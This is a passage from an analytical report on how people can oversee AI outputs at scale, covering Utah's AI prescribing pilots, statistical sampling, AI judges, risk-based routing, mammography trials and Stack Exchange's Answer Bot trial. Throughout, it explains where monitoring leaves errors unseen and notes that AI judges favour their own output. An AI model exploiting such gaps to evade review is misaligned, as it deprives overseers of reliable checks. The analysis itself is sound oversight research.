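A 95% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it may sound. If physicians would disagree with 7% of the AI's decisions in the long run, the AI would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases, though only about a 7% chance over 400. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also follow it when it is wrong, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did, which would raise the agreement rate without making the AI more accurate.

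A second physician helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of errors, together they miss 4%. But if the same persuasive recommendation misleads them both, the gain is much smaller, and the second physician still doubles the review time.

### Different patients and new models

The calculations above apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the first ones. Suppose 90% of early requests are simple, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are complicated, with an error rate of 8%. The average error rate is about 1.3%. If the share of complicated requests later rises to 40%, the average rises to 3.5%, even though the AI hasn't changed.

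This is why Utah's change to separate medication groups matters. In a mixed set of 250 prescriptions, a drug that accounts for 2% of them appears about five times. Five cases without errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 45% for that drug. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each group without finding an error lowers that limit to 1.2% per group, though a rare drug within a group could still have very few cases. Separate groups also make the first phase longer. With nine groups, for example, physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

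Nolla's pilot limits the problem by keeping the range of patients narrow. Its AI may prescribe only certain treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These limits probably do more than another hundred reviews would to keep later cases similar to the first ones.

Some errors also take time to appear. Doctronic's renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, so a patient may be harmed weeks after a physician has recorded the decision as correct. An evidence gate could therefore count only cases that are at least 90 days old.

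When a company changes its model, past reviews are evidence about the old version. Under the Doctronic agreement, the system's clinical guidelines and safety parameters are expected to be updated regularly, but no rule restarts full review after an update. Nolla's agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires written approval from all parties for changes to the company's proposal. Whether a new model counts as such a change depends on how precisely the proposal describes the system.

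Restarting from zero after every update would be safest, but a company that updates monthly might never leave the first stage. Running old cases through the new version and having physicians check only the decisions that changed would take less review. If the new version decided 3% of 1,250 old cases differently, physicians would have about 38 to review. But Doctronic's AI also questions patients about side effects and other medicines. Replaying old conversations can't show whether the new version would ask the right questions, so physicians would still need to review some new cases in full.

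### Returning to full review

For pilots like Nolla's, the office requires the company to report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's power to act alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic trigger, but the state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time.

A rule like this depends on someone noticing the problem. When physicians check 10% of cases, nine in ten errors fall outside the sample, so the rule relies heavily on reports from patients and pharmacists. Both can ask a physician to review a case, which helps, but neither is well placed to notice when the AI fails to ask a question it should have asked.

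The company also needs enough physicians to be able to return to full review. If each check takes four minutes, a physician who reviews for six hours a day can check 90 renewals. Phase two takes the same time because the physician still checks every renewal, only later. At a 10% sample, the same physician can oversee 900 renewals a day. If the company then returns to full review after a severe event, the physician can check only 90 of those renewals, and the other 810 patients have to wait or go elsewhere.

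A company could keep extra physicians on call in case it has to return to full review, or limit the number of patients to what it could handle under full review. The second option gives up most of the saving. The Doctronic agreement requires neither, and it sets no limit on how many renewals one physician may cover. An evidence gate can therefore let a system grow until returning to an earlier stage would be very disruptive, so both the company and the state have a reason to avoid it.

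### A maximum load per reviewer

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer. This limit is a capacity gate, because the organisation slows or pauses its AI agents when reviewers have too much to check.

Suppose a reviewer can properly check 15 routine requests or 4 large payments in an hour. If ten routine requests and two large payments arrive each hour, checking them takes 10/15 + 2/4, or about 1.17 hours. Pausing the agents behind three of the routine requests cuts this to about 0.97 hours, just under the one hour available. A sensible organisation would pause more agents than that, since waits get very long when the reviewer is busy almost all the time.

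Pausing agents works best when the work can be put off. If customers keep sending requests to a paused agent, the backlog builds up in front of the agent instead of the reviewer, and arrives in a burst when the agent restarts. Pausing an agent halfway through a job may also leave the job in a worse state than if the agent had never started.

The organisation also has to control the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs from those in which several organisations' agents interact and no single organisation can control the whole. A company can pause its own purchasing agent but not a supplier's, so it would need a rate limit on what outside agents send.

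It is unclear whether any organisation expands its use of AI only when reviewers have spare time. Companies rarely publish how many AI outputs each reviewer handles, so some may do this without outsiders knowing. A staged rollout such as Stack Exchange's site-by-site introduction of AI answers would be an example only if each new site had to wait until reviewers had spare time.

Utah may come closer to requiring one. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill the state published on 24 November 2026. The bill defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the output reaches that patient. Review wouldn't count if the clinician had too many outputs or too little time, checked only a sample, or checked only afterwards.

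The draft doesn't specify how many outputs per hour are too many, so a court or regulator would have to decide. The review in the second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot would not count as meaningful under the draft, so even an AI that met every evidence requirement could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. The draft would also require hospitals to record the version of each AI tool they run, which should make it easier to tell when old evidence no longer applies.

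### The cost of waiting

Slow expansion can also harm people, because a patient who cannot get a renewal may run out of medicine. Doctronic reports in its proposal, which is part of its agreement, that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The Utah Department of Commerce argues in *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* that faster and cheaper renewals prevent avoidable deterioration and free clinicians for complex cases.

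Suppose that waiting for a physician's approval does an average patient harm b. An error does harm h, and a share e of prescriptions contain an error that the physician would have caught. Issuing the prescription first does less harm if

b > e × h

After 100 cases without an error, the error rate e could still be about 3%. A cautious regulator would then let the AI prescribe before review only if an error were less than about 34 times as bad as the wait for review. After 1,250 cases without an error, that limit rises to about 420 times. For a heart drug that the patient has nearly run out of, both the wait and an error may be dangerous. For acne, most errors would be mild, but there is less reason to hurry because a day's wait does little harm.

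The wait in phase one may be short, however. Patients in the pilot still get their medicine once a physician has approved it. While volume is low, keeping full review mainly costs the company money. The harm to patients becomes serious when there are more requests than the physicians can handle and people who could have had a renewal that day are turned away.

The AI should also be compared with the care patients get now, not with perfect care. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. If their error rate is 2%, an AI with a rate of 1% is an improvement, even though it would probably fail a test that allows no errors in 250 cases. Utah could compare the two error rates by having physicians review a mix of clinicians' and AI renewals without knowing which were which.

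The state can't yet quantify the harm from delay. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. For example, the time from a patient's request to the pharmacy receiving the prescription becomes a benchmark only in phase three. Recording it from the first patient would take almost no physician time and would show how long people wait for approval while physicians still review everything.

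## Reviewing a sample or only the risky answers

A team that can't read every answer has to choose which ones to read. *Sampled review* picks them at random to estimate the quality of the whole batch. *Risk-based routing* sends reviewers the answers that a rule or model marks as likely to be wrong, so they correct more errors in the same time. A team that relies on routing still needs a random sample to estimate how many errors the routing misses.

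### The rule of three

The limits for Utah's prescribing pilots came from a formula that works for any random sample without errors. If a share p of a system's answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

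p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in 300 answers, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so a sample of 300 with no errors supports the same limit on the error rate whether the system wrote 10,000 answers or ten million. The hypothetical team of five can check 450 answers a day, so it could measure quality this way in less than a day, however many answers the system wrote.

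This conclusion requires a random sample, not the 300 most recent answers or the 300 that reviewers found easiest to check. As in the Utah pilots, the limit is also higher if reviewers overlook some errors.

When reviewers do find errors in the sample, they can estimate the overall error rate within a range. Six errors in 300 answers suggest a rate of 2%, but anything from about 0.7% to 4.3% is plausible. Halving the width of that range takes roughly four times as many checks.

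### What a sample leaves uncorrected

Random sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors. Suppose that 10,000 answers include ten harmful ones, and reviewers check 5% of the total. Each harmful answer has a 95% chance of escaping, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

The sample includes an average of 0.5 harmful answers. Reviewers would have to check 26% of the answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and more than 99% to have the same chance of seeing all ten.

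If reviewers find out what caused a harmful answer in the sample, they can still use it to find others. For example, if the AI got a wrong dose from an outdated table, the organisation can search for every answer that used that table.

The same problem arises inside a single long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examined partial checks of texts that make many claims, and found them least informative when a text is mostly right but contains a few hidden errors. If a text has one wrong claim among 20, checking five claims gives a 25% chance of finding it. If it has one among 100, the chance is 5%. The study recommends checking more claims in longer texts or limiting their length. It used sets of claims with known labels and assumed perfect checking, so real reviews of AI-written documents would probably find fewer errors.

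### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories have long used *acceptance sampling* to decide whether to ship a batch of goods. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of a handbook by NIST, the US standards institute, describes how inspectors count the defective items in a random sample, then accept the batch, reject it or, under some plans, draw another sample.

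In an example from Minitab's statistics software guide, *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, inspectors check 52 items and accept the batch if at most two are defective. This plan has about a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with an acceptable defect rate of 1.5%, and about a 10% chance of accepting one with an unacceptable rate of 10%.

The table below shows how the plan would work for batches of 1,000 AI answers. The last column assumes that people read every answer in a rejected batch.

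| Share of answers wrong | Chance of accepting the batch | Average number of answers read |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 96% | 93 |
| 3% | 80% | 246 |
| 5% | 51% | 512 |
| 10% | 10% | 908 |

If one batch arrives each day, the team of five can easily handle it when 1.5% of the answers are wrong. At 5%, the team would be overloaded because it would have to read about half the batches in full. An organisation could instead discard each rejected batch, fix the cause and generate the answers again. It would then have to hold every batch until reviewers had checked the sample, which would delay good answers too.

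An accepted batch with a 1.5% error rate still releases about 15 wrong answers. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls risks of 5% and 10% standard, but adds that other values may suit cases where defective items are costly. An error rate of 1.5% would be far too high for prescriptions. Requiring a sample of 300 answers to contain no errors would stop 95% of batches with an error rate of 1%, but also 45% of batches with an error rate of only 0.2%.

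Reviewers can learn more from the combined results of many batches than from a single batch. NIST distinguishes decisions about a particular batch from control of the process that produces it. This distinction matters for AI because the same model may write every batch. Reviewers can hardly distinguish an error rate of 1.5% from one of 3% with a single sample of 52 answers, but 20 such samples would contain about 16 errors at the lower rate and 31 at the higher rate.

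### Sampling each group separately

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested an AI pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time across 81 notes and 28 categories, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

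*Stratified sampling* deals with this by drawing a separate random sample from each group. Utah's pilot similarly requires 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medications.

The team must then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are about medicine, and the team checks 150 of these and 150 of the others. If 1 of the 150 ordinary answers and 9 of the 150 medical ones are wrong, the estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.67% + 0.1 × 6%, or 1.2%. Without weighting, it would be 10 in 300, or 3.3%.

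This method requires people to know in advance which groups might differ. The study of clinical notes also tested an adaptive auditor, a program that used the results so far to choose which case to check next. It learned to focus on the categories where the pipeline was least accurate, and it needed fewer checks than every other method except one that was given the weak categories at the start.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who use language models to label text build a test set that covers every label and time period and includes borderline cases. They should then keep the set unchanged so they can rerun it later and compare the results. But extra borderline cases will make the model look worse than it is on ordinary text, unless the researchers weight the results to correct for them.

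### Testing what lawyers discard

In lawsuits, parties often have to find the relevant documents in collections far too large to read in full. A program ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read those at the top. Before discarding the remaining documents, they can check a random sample of them for relevance.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines *elusion* as the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and *recall* as the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Elusion can be low even when recall is poor. If 1% of a million discarded documents are relevant, the review has missed 10,000. Its recall is 80% if it found 40,000 relevant documents, but only 33% if it found 5,000.

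According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample of that size can estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is for the worst case, where half of the discarded documents are relevant. At an elusion of 1%, the margin is about 0.4 points, so if the estimate is 10,000 missed documents out of a million discarded, the true number could be anywhere from about 6,000 to 14,000.

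Some lawyers use an "accept on zero" test. They stop reviewing if a sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant, and otherwise continue and test again later. Lewis and colleagues show that repeating the test makes it too lenient, because each test is another chance to draw a lucky sample and stop. If 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. If that share stayed at 1% through ten tests, the chance of at least one clean sample would be 40%. Further review between tests should lower the share, but the bias remains. The same bias affects an organisation that keeps sampling AI answers until a sample contains no errors.

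Their alternative sets the stopping point in advance. Reviewers first read a random sample until it contains a set number of relevant documents, then run the main review until they have found enough of those documents again. If the sample has 14 relevant documents, reviewers must find all 14 in the main review to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. If recall were below 80%, the chance of finding all 14 would be less than 0.8^14, or 4.4%. If the sample has 30 relevant documents, they need to find only 28.

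The larger sample takes more work at first but can save a lot later, because reviewers don't have to continue until they find the last document. In one of Lewis and colleagues' tests, the worst of 100 trials took 14 times as much total work with 14 sample documents as with 30.

### Correcting a machine's judgements

A language model can judge thousands of answers that nobody has time to read, but its judgements may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human-checked sample to correct for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

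θ = (mean of f over N unchecked items) − (mean of f − Y over n checked items)

where f is the machine's judgement and Y is the human one. For error rates, both are 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The second term measures how far the machine is off on average.

Suppose an AI judge marks 26% of 10,000 answers as wrong. People check 200 more answers from the same source and find 40 (20%) wrong. The judge marks 52 (26%) of those 200 as wrong, so it overstates the error rate by six percentage points. Subtracting those six points from its 26% rate on the 10,000 answers gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

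The human checks alone would also have given 20%, but with a wider margin. The 95% margin of the combined estimate is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance. When N is large, the margin depends mainly on how inconsistently the judge errs. If the judge marked 36 of the 40 wrong answers and 16 of the 160 right ones, the margin is 4.4 points. With human checks alone it would be 5.5, and people would have to check about 320 answers to match the combined estimate.

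The method works less well when errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, and that the judge marks as wrong 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It then marks 6.5% of all answers as wrong, more than three times the true rate. With 500 human checks, using the judge makes the estimate worse, widening the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points for the human checks alone to 2.0 for the corrected estimate.

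*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1, based on how useful its judgements are. In this example, the margin falls to 1.1 points, barely better than without the judge. If the judge marked only 0.5% of right answers as wrong, 500 human checks with the judge would be as precise as about 1,200 without it. When errors are rare, a judge must therefore raise very few false alarms to help measure quality.

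An older correction, by Rogan and Gladen, adjusts the judge's results using how often it is correct on right answers and on wrong ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this correction with prediction-powered inference for yes-or-no judgements. They proved that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates with large samples. Its weighted version is the most precise method possible for such judgements.

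Skipping the correction is risky even when a judge usually agrees with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on raw judge scores too often report differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A judge with a small, consistent preference for one system's style will make that system look better, and a larger sample will make the false result look more certain. Arawjo's software does not give a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels.

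A judge's instructions can also bias it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given mostly accepted examples in its prompt accepted far more answers than people did, which raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 percentage points. Mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect. The study tested only one pair of models, but the mistake would be easy to make, since an organisation with a fairly good AI has many more accepted answers than rejected ones to use as examples.

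Prediction-powered inference corrects only the overall estimate, so people still need another way to find out which of the 10,000 answers are wrong.

### Sending people the risky answers

Risk-based routing uses a screen, which may be a simple rule or another AI model, to decide which answers people read. Suppose that 10,000 answers include 200 wrong ones, or 2%. A screen flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones:

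| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Released without review | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The screen flags 650 of the 10,000 answers for people to read and misses 40 errors. The flagged answers contain 160 errors, while a random sample of 650 would contain only 13, so the screen lets reviewers see about 12 times as many errors in the same time. At four minutes per answer, the team of five needs about a day and a half to review the flagged answers, compared with 22 days for all 10,000.

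The screen flags only one right answer in 20, but right answers are so much more common than wrong ones that they make up three-quarters of the flagged answers. If the AI improved and only 0.5% of its answers were wrong, the same screen would flag 40 wrong answers and about 498 right ones. The reviewers' load would fall by only 17%, even though the AI made 75% fewer errors.

The blood-cell experiment suggests that routing may also make reviewers more attentive, because errors make up 25% of their queue instead of 2%. Reviewers will still miss some errors. If they miss a fifth of the flagged ones, 32 errors go out in addition to the 40 that the screen missed.

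When reviewers read only the risky answers, no reviewer is responsible for the rest. This method is therefore unsuitable where the law or the organisation requires a person to approve each answer, however accurate the screening is.

### Matching the threshold to reviewers' time

Most screens give each answer a risk score, and the organisation chooses the score above which people review it. A lower threshold catches more errors but sends more right answers to reviewers. For the same 10,000 answers, an illustrative screen might offer these choices:

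| Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers to review | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 316 | 80 |
| 80% | 5% | 650 | 40 |
| 90% | 15% | 1,650 | 20 |
| 95% | 30% | 3,130 | 10 |

If 10,000 answers arrive every day, the team of five has capacity for only the first option. Reviewing the 316 flagged answers brings the team's utilisation to 0.70, and adding 50 random checks of unflagged answers raises it to 0.81. The second option would need about nine reviewers to keep utilisation near 0.80.

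The table also shows whether hiring those reviewers would be worthwhile. Moving from the first option to the second means reading 334 more answers to catch 40 more errors, or about 33 minutes per extra error. Moving to the third takes 200 minutes per extra error, and moving to the fourth takes almost ten hours. Ten hours of a reviewer's time might be reasonable to prevent a serious medical error but not to correct a programming answer that fails to run.

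Instead of fixing the threshold, a team could read the 400 answers with the highest scores each day. This keeps its workload constant, but reviewers would let more errors through on days when the AI does badly. With a fixed threshold, the queue gets longer on those days, so the team can see the problem. If the organisation has to raise the threshold because reviewers are busy, it should record the change. Otherwise checking will decline without anyone noticing, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

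### Measuring what the screen missed

A team that reads only flagged answers will learn that 160 of the 650 are wrong, but it will miss the 40 errors among the unflagged answers. Complaints may reveal some of those, though many users won't notice an error or won't report it. The team therefore also needs to check a random sample of unflagged answers.

In the example, 0.43% of the unflagged answers are wrong. A sample of 300 would contain one or two errors on average, and none 28% of the time. By the rule of three, a sample with no errors would still be consistent with up to about 93 errors among the 9,350 unflagged answers, so the screen might be catching as few as 63% of errors.

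A small daily sample eventually gives a better estimate. At 50 checks a day, the team would check 3,000 unflagged answers in 60 working days and find about 13 errors. That would put the error rate among unflagged answers between roughly 0.2% and 0.7%, provided the AI, the screen and the questions stayed much the same. Reviewers see very few errors in this sample, so they may stop looking carefully. Mixing these answers with the flagged ones, without marking which are which, should help.

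The sample also provides representative data for improving the screen. If the organisation retrains it only on answers the old screen flagged for human review, the new version has little chance to learn from the errors the old one missed.

When there are few enough answers, people can check all the unflagged ones. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) audited 610 AI outputs whose results had passed an automatic comparison. Five more automatic checks flagged suspicious cases, but engineers reviewed every case, flagged or not, and made the decisions. Reviewing everything gives a direct measure of what the checks miss, though it saves no review time.

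### Mammograms with one reader or two

The best field evidence on risk-based routing comes from breast cancer screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the scans that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total.

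*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The share of screened women who were called back but did not have cancer was almost the same, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the standard group.

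Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

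ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the first of these results as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. But the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. This is strong evidence that the procedure saved almost half of the readings without missing many more cancers.

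The trial is weaker evidence for routing alone, because the AI did more than choose how many radiologists read each scan. It also highlighted suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, and radiologists could see the risk scores. Hernström and colleagues hoped the scores would make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The trial can't show how much each feature contributed.

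Radiologists often overruled the AI. They were told to call back the women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of them. The trial took place in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of scanner, and it counted readings rather than hours.

Other studies found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study in which one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and a Korean study in which a single radiologist found 13.8% more with AI support than without it. According to the review, these results should not be averaged with MASAI's because the studies addressed different questions.

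In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist was supposed to read every scan. The AI selected which scans got a second reading, whereas a screen for AI answers often determines whether anyone reads them at all. The trial supports reviewing low-risk items less, but not leaving them unreviewed.

### Language models that screen papers

Researchers reviewing a scientific field have to pick out the relevant papers from thousands of search results, and some now use a language model for the first round. In *Accelerating Discovery* (2025), a model screened 8,482 possible sources. Researchers then judged a random sample of 368 themselves, and the reported "positive percent agreement" was 96%.

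That number is a poor measure of how many relevant sources the model missed. The model marked only 11 of the 368 sources for inclusion. If the researchers also chose about 11, a program that rejected everything would have matched 97% of their inclusion decisions. A better test would have been to count the sources that the researchers wanted but the model rejected, and to sample more of the rejected sources if there were too few to tell.

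*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of tests for language models, sampled the papers that its automated screening had rejected. The screening discarded 980,323 papers at one stage. The author read the titles and abstracts of 200 of these, and the full text where necessary, without seeing the model's labels or explanations, and found none eligible.

By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the discarded papers could still be eligible, which is about 14,600 papers. The author rightly calls the result a limited check, "not proof of negligible omissions". Even when a sample contains no eligible papers, the small percentage that could have been missed can be a large number if the discarded pile is huge. To lower the limit to 1,000 papers, the author would have had to read about 2,900 discarded papers without finding an eligible one.

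### When the screen makes the same mistakes

An AI used to check another AI's answers may share its blind spots. If both learned the same false claim from their training data, the generator will produce it and the screen will let it through. The risk is higher when an organisation uses the same model for both jobs. Arawjo notes that language-model judges tend to favour their own output, as well as longer and more confident answers.

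In the earlier example, the screen flags 80% of wrong answers. Suppose instead that half of the 200 errors come from misconceptions the screen shares with the generator, and that it flags these only 5% of the time, the same rate as for right answers. If it still flags 80% of the rest, it catches 85 errors and misses 115 instead of 40. Reviewers would then read 575 answers instead of 650 and find fewer errors, so the AI would seem to have improved to a manager who looks only at the queue.

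The random sample of unflagged answers would probably reveal the problem. Of the unflagged answers, 1.2% would be wrong instead of 0.43%, and a sample of 300 would have only about a 2.5% chance of containing no wrong answers. This works because a random draw doesn't depend on what either AI can recognise. However, the human reviewers may believe the same false claim or accept it when the answer sounds convincing. For important topics, they should check the sample against primary sources or run the code.

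Mammography shows how a test of a screening tool can miss such blind spots. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies of the AI used in MASAI. The AI gave its top risk score to 87–90% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which they had not found. Testing the AI only on cancers that radiologists had caught would have greatly overestimated how many it could find. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier scan, so 45% isn't necessarily a poor result.

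*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, a newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of screening-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. An organisation that tests new versions of its screen on errors its reviewers have already found could likewise see steady progress while the screen gets no better at finding the errors they miss.

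Using a model from another company as the screen may help, but the two models probably learned from much of the same text, so they may miss some of the same errors. It may be better to give the screen information or tools that the generator lacked, such as a current database of drug doses or a program that runs the code. The organisation can then check whether the screen misses fewer errors by comparing how often people find errors in unflagged answers before and after the change.

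## Publishing an answer once enough reviewers approve

When an organisation sends reviewers only the risky answers, the rest go out unread. *Threshold verification* holds back every answer until a set number or combination of reviewers has approved it. An answer that nobody has time to read stays unpublished and so does no harm, but each published answer takes up several people's time.

### Private answers on Stack Exchange

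*Answer Assistant*, an announcement by Stack Overflow, describes a trial of this approach with AI answers that Stack Exchange began in December 2024. A language model wrote an answer to a question that met criteria set for each site. At first, only moderators and logged-in users with enough reputation (points that people earn mainly when others vote for their posts) could see the answer. It was labelled as private, possibly incorrect and in need of verification. Once enough users had verified the answer and its score was positive, it became public under the account name Answer Bot.

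According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, sites could restrict the trial by a question's age and whether it already had answers, and users needed 50 reputation points. A vote for an answer normally earns its author 10 points, so five votes were enough to reach 50. Someone with 50 points has taken part in the site but may know nothing about the subject of a particular question.

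The announcement doesn't specify how many approvals an answer needed or how many answers the AI could write. Answer Bot's profile said only that it would occasionally look at old unanswered questions, so outsiders can't calculate how much work the trial created for reviewers.

The company chose sites whose moderators agreed to take part. In September 2024 it had raised the idea with moderators across the network and offered them $20 each for feedback, according to a comment in *Timeline for What is "Answer Bot" and what is it doing?*. The first test began on 5 December on Web Applications, a site about online services such as Gmail. Only moderators were supposed to see it, but other users noticed the new account, so staff had to explain the experiment earlier than planned. By 17 December the company had switched the test off there and started it on three other sites, Raspberry Pi, User Experience,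 and Arts and Crafts. More users gained access in early 2025.

### The moderators' experience

In February 2025 a Web Applications moderator who posts as Blindspots wrote on the site's discussion board that the bot's answers were too long, repetitive and mostly mediocre. Reviewing, verifying and editing them took "substantial effort" even on familiar subjects, and more on subjects the moderator couldn't readily check. Blindspots doubted that many users were able and willing to do this work, feared that the bot would put experts off writing answers, and opposed continuing the experiment.

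Blindspots had been optimistic about the trial beforehand and praised the staff who ran it, so hostility to AI doesn't explain the verdict. Still, the verdict reflects one person's experience on one site. Another participant in the early test, who posts as goldilocks, thought more than half of the answers were reasonable, which was valuable for questions nobody else had answered. The two views are compatible, since reviewers still have to work out which answers are reasonable.

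The answers came from 2024 models, and current models would write better ones. Answers were easy to shorten even then, and staff said they had refined the prompt after moderators complained. Better models help less when reviewers don't know the subject, because making an answer more likely to be right doesn't make it much easier for them to check.

Using old, unanswered questions kept the AI from competing with people's answers, but it also made verification harder. A question may have gone unanswered because it was unclear or because nobody on the site knew the subject. If nobody knew the subject, there is probably nobody to verify the AI's answer either.

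### How the trial ended

Philippe, a staff member, replied to Blindspots that it was "very likely that this experiment will conclude" without becoming a permanent feature, at least without a massive overhaul. A few days later, Philippe added that it was fairly safe to say the experiment would not spread to more sites. The company later rewrote its description of the trial in the past tense.

Stack Overflow does not seem to have published any results from the trial, such as how many answers passed or how many of those were wrong. *Community Products roadmap update, April 2025* (2025) leaves the trial out of its list of work from January to March, and *Community Products roadmap update, July 2025* (2025) doesn't mention it either. So we know that the company gave up on this version, but not how accurate threshold verification was.

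By July the company was developing a separate AI search site, which became AI Assist. At its launch, Stack Overflow (2025) explained that the tool draws on answers from Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange when it can find them. Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* adds that it prioritises content the community has verified. This uses reviewers' time better, because one checked answer can support thousands of AI responses. However, nobody checks whether the AI summarises that answer correctly or applies it to the right problem. In June 2026 the company launched a test version of a service that lets AI agents share checked technical knowledge with each other, according to HWSW's *Elindult az „AI-ügynökök Stack Overflowja”* (2026).

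### The value of each approval

Suppose reviewers approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and judge independently. If a is the chance that one reviewer approves, the chance that at least two out of three do is

3a²(1 − a) + a³

This gives a right answer a 97% chance of being published and a wrong one a 22% chance. If all three reviewers must approve, the chance is a³, or 73% for a right answer and 3% for a wrong one. Requiring all three approvals keeps out most of the wrong answers that two approvals would let through, but also rejects about a quarter of the right ones.

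The accuracy of published answers also depends on the AI's accuracy. A reviewer is three times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one, so each approval triples the odds that the answer is right. If half of the AI's answers are right, the odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 27 to 1 after three approvals, so 3.6% of the answers with three approvals are wrong. If 90% of the AI's answers are right, the odds start at 9 to 1 and reach 27 to 1 after one approval. A better model could therefore save two reviews per answer. This assumes that reviewers still reject 70% of wrong answers, which is doubtful if the remaining errors are rarer and harder to spot.

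In this example, a rejection is stronger evidence than an approval. A wrong answer is seven times as likely as a right one to be rejected, so each rejection divides the odds that an answer is right by seven. If half of the AI's answers are right, one with two approvals and one rejection has a 56% chance of being right, and one with three approvals and two rejections has only a 36% chance. Both have a positive score. The trial also required a minimum number of verifications, but subtracting rejections from approvals still gives rejections too little weight when reviewers are lenient.

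Voting rights can make this worse. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow users need 15 reputation points to vote for a post but 125 to vote against it. If the trial kept similar limits, a user with 60 points could have raised a private answer's score but not lowered it.

### Sixty reviewers and a hundred answers

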